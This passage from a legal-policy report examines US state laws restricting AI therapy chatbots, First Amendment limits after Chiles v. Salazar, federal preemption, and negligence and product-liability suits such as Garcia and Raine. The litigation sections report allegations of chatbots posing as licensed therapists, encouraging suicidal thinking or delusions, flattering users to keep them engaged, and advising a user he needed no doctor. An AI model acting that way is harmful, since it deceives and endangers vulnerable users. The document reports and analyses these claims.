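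This defence comes closer than anything else in the state laws to giving a chatbot a scope of practice. The company puts the limits in writing and loses its protection if it exceeds them. But the company writes this scope itself, while a legislature writes a counsellor's, and the company can choose to do without the defence. It could also set generous limits, so the scheme's value depends on how critically the state reads what companies file.

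### California's vetoed bill

California came close to joining the states that regulate the service. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 was meant to let AI help with administration and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. A health workers' union and associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists sponsored the bill. According to the California Assembly's analysis, TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

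By July, legislators had narrowed the bill considerably. They had removed emotional support and reassurance from the April definition of psychotherapeutic communication. The bill now defined psychotherapy as diagnosing or treating a disorder, with no mention of improving mental health, and it excluded general wellness guidance. It also allowed an AI system to treat clients directly if the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy rules. For the wider public, the main restriction was that nobody could advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. An Illinois court would have found Maya's exercise easier to decide under this text, which suggests fairly clearly that a general assistant may lead it.

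The California Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate gave its final approval by 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. In his veto message, he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill would have allowed an AI system to score a depression questionnaire but required a licensed person to interpret the result. A health system that sends such a questionnaire to every patient could have needed thousands of approvals for people with nothing wrong. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement, and on the same day signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed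 clinicians in health facilities.

His screening example concerns clinics, where a professional is already involved, and has little to do with companion chatbots sold as therapists. Yet the ban on those chatbots failed with the rest of the bill. AB 489 still covers a chatbot that implies it holds a licence. It is less clear whether the law covers one whose maker advertises "AI therapy" and discloses that no licensed person is involved.

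Both supporters and opponents of a ban can cite the shortage of therapists. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla's office used the figure to explain why people turn to chatbots that may harm them. An opponent could use it to ask where those people would go for help if the chatbots were banned.

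### Penalties and enforcement

The table compares the laws in force or due to take effect. A dash marks a detail that the summaries by Becker's and the law firms omit, though the statute itself may well specify it.

| State | What the law forbids or requires | Penalty | Enforcer | Can users sue under it? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No therapy unless a licensed person conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | No right in the act | August 2025 |
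| Rhode Island | Much as in Illinois | None specified; an injunction or loss of licence is likely | — | — | 22 June 2026 (disputed) |
| Vermont | No mental health services from companies unless a professional provides them | As for consumer protection violations | Attorney General | Yes | 17 June 2026 |
| Maine | No therapy unless a licensed person delivers it | As for unfair trade practices | Attorney General | Probably, if they lose money | 29 July 2026 |
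| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on therapists' use of AI | — | — | — | 12 August 2026 |
| Tennessee | No AI system that represents itself as a qualified mental health professional | — | — | — | 1 July 2026 |
| Nebraska | No claim that a service is designed for professional care; disclosure of AI | — | — | — | 2027 |
| Nevada | No claim to provide professional care; no system specifically programmed for it | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | No | 1 July 2025 |
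| Utah | Disclosure, privacy and advertising rules for mental-health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | No | 7 May 2025 |

Sources disagree on when Rhode Island's law takes effect. Becker's gives 1 January 2027, while Nixon Peabody's *rhode island joins the wave of states regulating ai in healthcare* (2026) gives 22 June 2026, the day of enactment. Becker's may have confused this law with the state's separate law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in 2027.

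The right to sue in Vermont's bill could matter more than the size of any fine. The bill, which the Vermont Legislature passed, gives private parties the rights and remedies of the state's Consumer Protection Act, so a user can bring a case without waiting for the Attorney General to act. In Illinois, Maya could only complain to the department and hope it would investigate.

Most of these laws are only months old, and complaints currently give a better idea than fines of how enforcement might develop. California's Board of Behavioral Sciences reported in 2026 that it had received a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. Its three examples all concern therapists. One used AI to write notes after the client had refused, one accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and one used AI to guide a live session. A licensing board should probably expect this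 pattern, because clients know their therapist is licensed and can find out who issued the licence, while few users of a general assistant would think to complain about it to a board for counsellors.

Even if they did, the board might not know whether the case fell under its authority. California has separate boards for doctors, psychologists, nurses and the professions that the Board of Behavioral Sciences oversees. The board pointed out that if a chatbot provided therapy without claiming to be a particular kind of professional, it would not clearly belong to any of them, and SB 903 never resolved this. Illinois and Nevada avoided the confusion by each naming a single agency. The California board expected the bill to bring about 150 more complaints a year against licensees and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them, but it could not estimate the work from cases against companies.

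A state can also act without a new statute, as Pennsylvania did against Character Technologies. The new laws add most to existing law when a chatbot provides treatment without claiming a licence, but those are also the cases where an agency would have to prove what counts as therapy.

### Why the counts of "ban" states differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review in November, lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A few weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), published by the app maker Veisund, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. MultiState's map from April shows five: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. Only Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee appear on all three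 lists, and Tennessee's law bans only the claim to be a professional, not AI therapy itself.

The sources differ partly because Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont acted after MultiState drew its map. Moen included only laws he could read on an official site, which probably explains the two missing states. The remaining differences depend on what each source was counting. Utah belongs on a list of laws about mental-health chatbots but not on a list of bans, and Idaho and Nebraska can count as states with therapy laws or with companion-chatbot laws.

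If "ban" means that a company may not offer AI therapy even when it describes the product honestly, the count at the end of 2026 is six, which is Becker's seven without Tennessee. Any of these totals could easily mislead a company that makes general assistants. It might withdraw from Tennessee, where it only needs to prevent its model from posing as a professional, and overlook Nebraska, which is on none of the three lists but will require it to tell all users that they are talking to AI.

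## The argument for reserving therapy to licensed people

People who defend laws like the Illinois act usually rely on an argument with four premises, even if they seldom set it out this way:

1. Licensing protects people in mental health care from harm.
2. A machine that does a therapist's work brings the same risks as an unlicensed person.
3. People who cannot get therapy from AI will see a licensed person instead.
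4. A state has the legal power to impose the restriction.

Mario Treto, head of IDFPR, said that residents deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" and not from computer programs (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the California Psychological Association, a sponsor of the vetoed SB 903, argued that a chatbot cannot provide clinical judgement, accountability or human connection. Both Treto and the association assume that licensing is beneficial.

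### What licensing does for clients

The clearest evidence that a licence can save lives comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. Requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, and may have modestly reduced infant deaths too. But childbirth was far more dangerous then, and basic training could probably prevent many deaths. Kiser used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. The new licence gave women more choice of provider, and home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants.

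Licences usually reduce supply and raise prices. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. On average, it eliminated 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation, and workers bore 70% of that loss. Consumers lost less than the higher prices suggest, because they were willing to pay about $8 more for every $10 that licensing added to the price. That could reflect better work or just more confidence in the worker. The method needs unlicensed states for comparison, so it reveals little about a profession that every state licenses.

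Research on quality in other occupations is less favourable to licensing. In the findings closest to therapy, from research reported by the think tank American Experiment, licensing workers in social services and nursing homes did not improve their service. *Appendix C*, a table of earlier studies compiled by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, includes one in which stricter education rules for accountants had no effect on how fast they were promoted or how long they stayed at a firm. Both organisations oppose much occupational licensing, although the institute's table lists the midwifery result as positive. Accountants and midwives are a poor guide to therapists, because therapists' mistakes are harder to count than deaths.

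Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor with a doctorate and a Virginia licence, wanted to see clients in Washington, D.C., by video, but the city told her she needed its licence too. In *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the city, after ample time to gather evidence, could not identify any poor care or unethical conduct by unlicensed counsellors there. When the rule was adopted, city officials had testified that they knew of no public need for it. The missing evidence is only weak support for the view that licensing is unnecessary, because an effective ban leaves few unlicensed counsellors to study. Still, a government that restricts a profession for decades might be expected to have some record of the harm it was preventing.

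The best argument for licensing therapists is probably that it lets the state remove bad ones. The city's evidence included a lobbyist's letter about a New York psychiatrist who lost his licence in the 1970s for sexual relationships with patients and reportedly went on working as a "psychotherapist". If the state protects only the title of psychiatrist, it cannot stop someone like him from seeing patients. The judge was not convinced that Washington's law would stop him either, since it lets anyone call themselves a "counselor".

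Critics also suspect that licensing serves the people who already hold licences. IDFPR gave them some support when it said the Illinois act would protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. A law can protect both jobs and patients, as a ban on unqualified surgeons does. But the two aims conflict when there are too few therapists, because protecting therapists' jobs does not help the people who go without care.

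On this evidence, the first premise is plausible but weaker than its defenders assume. The evidence is stronger for discipline than for long training requirements, and this is a problem for the rest of the argument because a state cannot discipline a language model.

### Whether a machine brings the same risks

The clinicians cited by Padilla's office list several dangers of chatbot therapists: poor privacy, little knowledge of the client's background, overreliance, wrong recommendations, and an inability to perceive tone of voice and eye contact. The head of California's association of marriage and family therapists adds that the technology can worsen psychotic episodes and validate clients instead of guiding them. The office presents no evidence of how often these problems occur. Human therapists also recommend the wrong treatment, and volunteers on text-based crisis lines cannot make eye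 contact either. But psychosis is a serious concern, because a person losing touch with reality may need someone to disagree with them.

Software also doesn't pose some of the risks that licensing boards deal with most. Maya's assistant will not be drunk or exhausted, and it cannot meet her for sex, so a board's power to remove a predatory psychiatrist has no obvious use here.

The largest added risk is that every copy of a model can make the same mistake. If a model had 100 million weekly users, about 150,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations each week, at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If a fault led the model to mishandle only 1% of those conversations, it would fail about 1,500 people a week. A counsellor would be unlikely to fail that many people in her whole career, even if she mishandled every suicidal client she met.

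A technology company could reply that uniformity also makes mistakes easier to find and fix. Its engineers can test a model on thousands of suicidal messages before releasing it, and a correction can reach every user the same day. A licensing board can't test a counsellor this way, so it relies on degrees and supervised hours as the best available signs of how she will treat future clients. If the company can observe a model's behaviour directly, it has less need of such signs.

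This answer is sound but limited. Single chatbot replies are much easier to test than a month of conversations in which each reply depends on the last, and trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots are usually too small to detect a rare fault. An update can also introduce a new fault for all users at once. A counsellor may see from a client's face that an exercise has gone badly and stop, but nobody at the company will learn that Maya's exercise went badly unless someone checks.

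The second premise is therefore wrong as stated, because chatbots bring different risks. Some of these may be worse, and they give a state good reason to regulate chatbots. But a fault shared by every copy of a chatbot calls for testing before release and a way to report failures afterwards, and a therapist's licence provides neither.

### Where people would go instead

A ban does the most good if the people it turns away find a therapist, but many would struggle to find one. The shortage that Padilla's office described in California is national. In 2024, more than a third of Americans lived in areas that the federal government designated as having too few mental health providers. In the federal government's 2023 household survey, nearly half of adults with a mental illness had received no treatment in the past year. Some did not want treatment, but the KFF poll suggests that lack of access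 is a major reason many young adults take health questions to AI.

The same poll found that 42% of people who used AI for their mental health followed up with a professional. An opponent of bans could say that the AI encouraged people to seek care, while a supporter could say that it delayed them, or that the other 58% settled for a substitute. The poll can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show what these people would have done without AI.

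How much this matters depends on how good the chatbot is. Suppose seeing a therapist would help Maya five times as much as talking to the chatbot. A ban then helps people like her, on average, only if it leads more than one in five of them to see a therapist. If the chatbot does more harm than good, the ban helps even if none of them see one. So people who disagree about the third premise may really be disagreeing about the second.

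Illinois offers a chance to learn what people do when they lose access to an AI therapy product. According to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, providers such as Ash, an AI therapy product, blocked users in the state while working out what compliance required. A survey of those users could show how many found a counsellor, how many gave up, and how many opened another chatbot. The last group could well be the largest, because general assistants remain legal on the narrower reading of the Illinois act and most people already know of one. If so, the ban would have moved people from a product designed for mental health to one that was not, which neither side wants.

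Supporters of the ban can accept that there is a shortage and argue that the state could make more licensed people available. Brokamp had turned away Washington residents who contacted her, and said in a statement from the Institute for Justice (2026), which represents her, that it had been very difficult to tell clients she could not help them. The city had relaxed its rules for some out-of-state counsellors during the pandemic, and it gave the court no evidence that this harmed anyone. It has also joined the Counseling Compact, which lets counsellors licensed in one member state practise in the others, but "unforeseen events" have delayed the scheme.

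Recognising other states' licences, though, mostly redistributes therapists' hours and does little for a country with too few therapists. Training more takes years, and supervising each trainee takes some of an experienced clinician's time. Maya needs help sooner. The third premise is probably false for most people who now turn to chatbots, at least in the short term.

### Licensing talk after *Chiles v. Salazar*

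Courts have long let states license doctors. Therapy is harder to fit into that tradition because therapists mostly talk, and the First Amendment protects speech. The strength of that protection depends on the kind of law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A rule about conduct usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

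Some federal courts used to treat "professional speech", meaning personal advice from a licensed expert, as a separate category with weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, a case about notices that California required pregnancy centres to display. States may still require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects what professionals say.

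In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. The lower courts had held that the ban regulated conduct, but on 31 March the Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a counsellor's words do not become conduct because the state calls them a treatment. The ban also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a young client accept his sexual orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, SCOTUSblog reported, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

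Colorado had compared its ban to ordinary medical licensing, and Gorsuch's response is the most important passage for AI therapy laws. He rejected the comparison for two reasons. First, licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs without dictating her opinions. This supports Illinois's act, which requires a qualification regardless of what a therapist believes. Second, the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976. A tradition that recent is unlikely to exempt counselling licences from the usual First Amendment tests, which weakens Illinois's position.

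Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law which singled out a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". A ban on unlicensed therapy is probably such a law. Reason's *Does the First Amendment Protect the Right To Practice Therapy Without a License?* (2026) illustrates the distinction with two older cases. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago rule that banned picketing near schools unless the picket concerned a labour dispute, because the rule depended on the message. In 1989 it upheld a New York rule that made performers in Central Park use the city's sound equipment, whatever they played. A therapy licence resembles the Chicago rule because it applies only to conversations about certain troubles, but it also resembles the New York rule because the state wants to control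 who provides the service, whatever opinions they express.

In June 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in Brokamp's case that Washington's licence requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test, so he did not have to choose between these views. The city lacked evidence of harm and had an obvious alternative, recognising Brokamp's Virginia licence. Washington has appealed. An appeals court had earlier upheld New York's requirement against a challenge by Brokamp, relying on the state legislature's detailed findings that untrained or unethical practitioners hurt patients.

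Only part of Kelly's reasoning would help the maker of a therapy chatbot. His ruling covers one well-qualified woman, and a chatbot has no Virginia licence to recognise. But Illinois would still have to prove that AI therapy causes real harm and that its ban reduces that harm. A company would also argue that the state could have used a lighter rule, and could cite Utah's conditions for mental-health chatbots. AEI, a free-market think tank, recommended Utah's approach over the Illinois ban. Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles*, AEI also suggested that the case might show how to challenge the ban. Illinois lets clergy and peer supporters hold similar conversations without a licence, so it would need to explain why software is more dangerous. Its best answer is probably that a single fault in a chatbot can affect many users.

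Laws against false claims are much safer from First Amendment challenges. Fraud is one of the few categories of speech that the Court has historically left outside strict scrutiny, so Tennessee can probably forbid a chatbot to pose as a psychologist. Nebraska's requirement to tell users they are talking to AI looks like the factual disclosure that *NIFLA* allows. Gorsuch also distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban, because a client who sues must prove that the therapist's breach of duty injured her. A state that made companies pay for proven injuries would therefore face fewer First Amendment problems than one that banned the conversation in advance.

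The professions are worried about how far *Chiles* might reach. The American Counseling Association filed a brief supporting Washington against Brokamp, and NASW, the social workers' association, says the decision raises concerns about how courts will treat professional standards of care. A commentary in the Daily Journal overstates the ruling, at least for consent, when it argues that every law on informed consent and mandatory reporting must now meet strict scrutiny. Gorsuch wrote that informed-consent laws usually escape strict scrutiny because they accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement, though he did not say the same of consent to a conversation. The Institute for Justice argues that the First Amendment forbids licence requirements for all jobs that consist of speaking, including law, but no court has yet gone that far.

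### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Chiles and Brokamp are people who want to speak to clients, but a language model has no constitutional rights, so its maker or users would have to bring the claim. Elon Musk's company xAI argued in its suit against Colorado's law on AI discrimination that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the argument.

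Other courts have been cautious. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, in a case over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge held personalised feeds for minors to be a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. A state could make a similar argument about an assistant that adapts to each reply. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed selects posts that others have written, whereas Maya's assistant writes new sentences to advise her, and these look much more like what Chiles says to her clients.

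Maya may have the strongest claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to give it, and she wants to read what the assistant writes. If courts accept that argument, it will matter less that no human wrote the words. Even then, Illinois could still try to show that its ban passes the relevant test. On the fourth premise, a state can very probably restrict what companies claim about their chatbots, but it remains uncertain whether it can ban the service.

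### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, even one that respects free speech. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that overrides state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. Such an order directs federal officials but cannot repeal an Illinois statute. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the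 onerous laws by 11 March 2026 but had still not published a list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named. xAI sued over that law on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement in May. The dispute concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it offers little guidance on therapy laws. But it shows that a federal lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules.

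In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Even if the FTC had that authority, therapy laws would be difficult to override because states have traditionally decided who may practise a health profession.

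The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for companies that deploy AI. The Illinois ban would probably survive, since it governs who may offer a service. Utah's scheme is slightly more at risk, because a company that wants the legal defence it offers must file a written policy with the state on how it tests its chatbot. That requirement resembles transparency about risks, although filing is optional.

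Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that federal law set only a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves her version's chances. If Congress ever extended such a floor to mental-health chatbots, a court might have to decide whether the Illinois ban protects people like Maya better than Utah's conditions do.

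## Duty of care when no licence is held

Licensing laws mostly let a state act against a company. An injured user who wants compensation is more likely to rely on negligence law, which applies to people whether or not they hold a licence. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by taking too little care, that the breach caused her harm, and that she suffered damage a court can compensate. For example, a driver who runs a red light but hits nobody has breached his duty, but nobody can claim damages from him.

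### Person, professional and product

Courts judge most people by what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, and they judge companies in much the same way. They judge a counsellor by what a reasonable counsellor would have done. If Maya tells a friend that she has thought of suicide, the friend does well to listen and urge her to get help. A counsellor should also ask Maya whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out. If the case went to court, another counsellor would normally testify about whether Maya's counsellor had done enough.

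Products fall under a different standard, strict liability, in which a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit by a ChatGPT user who survived a suicide attempt, sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about or could have discovered.

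### When someone must try to prevent a suicide

The law does not generally require people to rescue each other. A stranger who reads a suicidal message online may ignore it without owing damages. The exception is a special relationship, which requires a person to act. A hospital has one with a psychiatric patient on its ward, because it can watch and restrain him. California courts have gone further and recognised a therapist's duty to take precautions for a suicidal patient who lives at home.

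Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979, aged 24, after pastors at his Los Angeles church had counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were unlicensed, had no such duty, partly because the counselling was voluntary and non-commercial and the church did not have him in custody. A company that makes an AI assistant doesn't have custody of its users either, but it runs a business, so the decision protects it less than it protected the pastors.

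A person with no duty to help can also acquire one by starting to help. Suppose a crisis-line volunteer tells a caller's sister that he is sending an ambulance, and then forgets. The sister stays at home because she believes him. Whether or not he has a licence, he may be liable if his carelessness increased the danger or if someone came to harm by relying on his promise.

Maya could argue that her assistant made a similar promise. According to the Lines complaint, OpenAI's GPT-4o model used phrases such as "I'm here for you". She would still need to show that she relied on her assistant's words, perhaps by not calling her sister that night, and a court might find them too vague to count as a promise. Lines does claim negligent undertaking, but he bases that claim on an allegation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally took over the safety work before GPT-4o's release and cut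 it from months to days.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim.

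The judge did not accept that the company had a special relationship with Sewell. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of him and relied instead on its control over the app, but cited no case where such control was enough. Florida's rule is narrow because it rests on a hospital's power to confine and supervise a patient. On that reasoning, a counsellor who sees a client for an hour a week might have no special duty to prevent his suicide, though she would still have to treat him competently.

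Garcia succeeded on the broader Florida principle that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must reduce it or take precautions. She had alleged that the company knew of the dangers when it released the app, and that allegation was enough to establish a duty. The same reasoning could easily apply to a general assistant, because the duty comes from releasing the product rather than from a relationship with a particular user. However, the duty only requires a company to take the care a reasonable company would, rather than meet a clinician's standard of care.

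Sewell had also talked to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist". The judge found that Garcia had properly alleged deception by characters posing as mental health professionals, but noted that she never said Sewell believed they were licensed. Her claim for deceptive trade practices survived because she alleged that he believed the characters were real.

The ruling was never tested at trial, so no jury decided whether the company was careless or whether it caused Sewell's death. In July 2025 the judge refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement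 or ask to reopen the case. ABC 17 News adds that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn, so the duty his parents allege is mainly that of a product's maker. They also accuse OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, using California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over a business practice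 that breaks another law.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that one of the parents' central arguments about design is that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's defences include misuse of the product and limits on its liability. The family's side replied that OpenAI had twice changed the model's written rules to require the model to engage in discussions of self-harm.

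On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) to coordinate twelve Californian suits, including *Raine*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) notes that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Some claimants are bereaved families, and others are users who say ChatGPT harmed them directly. The order settles where the cases should be heard but does not decide liability.

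Several later suits rely more openly on licensing law. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a man with a disorder of the nervous system, wrote him a recovery plan and convinced him that he did not need a doctor. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that the claimants in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case about a murder-suicide, accuse the company of practising psychology without a licence. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case while a similar one continued in state court, but he did not rule on the licensing claim. He refused because the state case might not resolve the matter, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

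### Nine states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

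Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate lawsuits on 14 October, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also say that the company made its models agreeable and human-sounding to keep people using them. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

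The October suits therefore rest mainly on a duty not to mislead, a breach of which is easier to prove than a breach of the duty of care. A state that shows a safety claim was deceptive usually does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a court may decide such a case on OpenAI's advertising and public statements, and its decision may give little guidance on how an assistant should have answered a suicidal user. Florida's negligence counts address that question more directly. When Bernard and Hendrix wrote in mid-October, the claims were still awaiting consideration in all nine states.

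### Product or service

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. If a novel inspires someone to hurt himself, his family cannot sue the publisher as they could sue the maker of a faulty ladder. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its app was a service, but the judge held that it was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge counted missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms as design.

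This distinction works better for age checks than for Maya's second week. If her assistant gives a bad reply to a suicidal message, the harm comes from a sentence. Her lawyers would have to trace it to a design choice, such as training that made the model too agreeable or a memory feature that built up her dependence. The Lines complaint takes this approach. A company could reasonably object that every sentence a model writes results from its training, so the exception for ideas would disappear. But a novelist does not adjust each page to a reader in distress, and the reasons for protecting books apply less clearly to a product that does. If a court called the assistant a service instead, Maya could still sue for negligence, but she would have to prove the company had been careless.

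### Suicide and the chain of causation

In older cases, courts usually treated suicide as a free and independent act for which nobody else was legally responsible. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or had driven the victim to lose control of his actions. Illinois, where Maya lives, still starts from the old rule. In *Turcios v. DeBruler Co.* (2015), a man killed himself after his landlord began demolishing the building where his family still lived. The state's Supreme Court rejected the claim over his death because the family had not shown that suicide was a likely result of the landlord's conduct.

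OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would be hard for the company to call such conversations unforeseeable. But knowing that some users are suicidal is different from knowing that a particular kind of reply is likely to lead to a suicide. The claim is much stronger if the assistant encouraged Maya than if it failed to help her.

Her lawyers would also have to show that she would not have been hurt anyway. OpenAI says its response to the Raines involves "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Lines alleges that he had managed his bipolar disorder and had no suicidal thoughts before his conversations with GPT-4o became destructive in March 2025. If he can prove this, it would help his case. The transcripts in these cases record what the user and the model wrote, often up to the last hour. Few malpractice cases have such detailed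 evidence, but even a complete transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Whether unlicensed practice proves negligence

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can use the breach of a safety law as proof, or partial proof, of carelessness. In California, she must show that the defendant broke the law, that this caused her injury, and that the law was meant to protect people like her from that kind of injury. The court then presumes that the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise.

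Lines relies on two laws. The first, AB 489, bans AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. It took effect in January 2026, months after his suicide attempt, so it probably cannot help him. The second is California's much older ban on practising medicine without a certificate. He says ChatGPT explained the cause of his nerve pain, called the pain a "good sign" and advised him about his medication. This is closer to medicine than anything Maya's assistant did, but he must still connect that advice to his suicide attempt, which he attributes mainly to the model's encouragement of his religious delusions.

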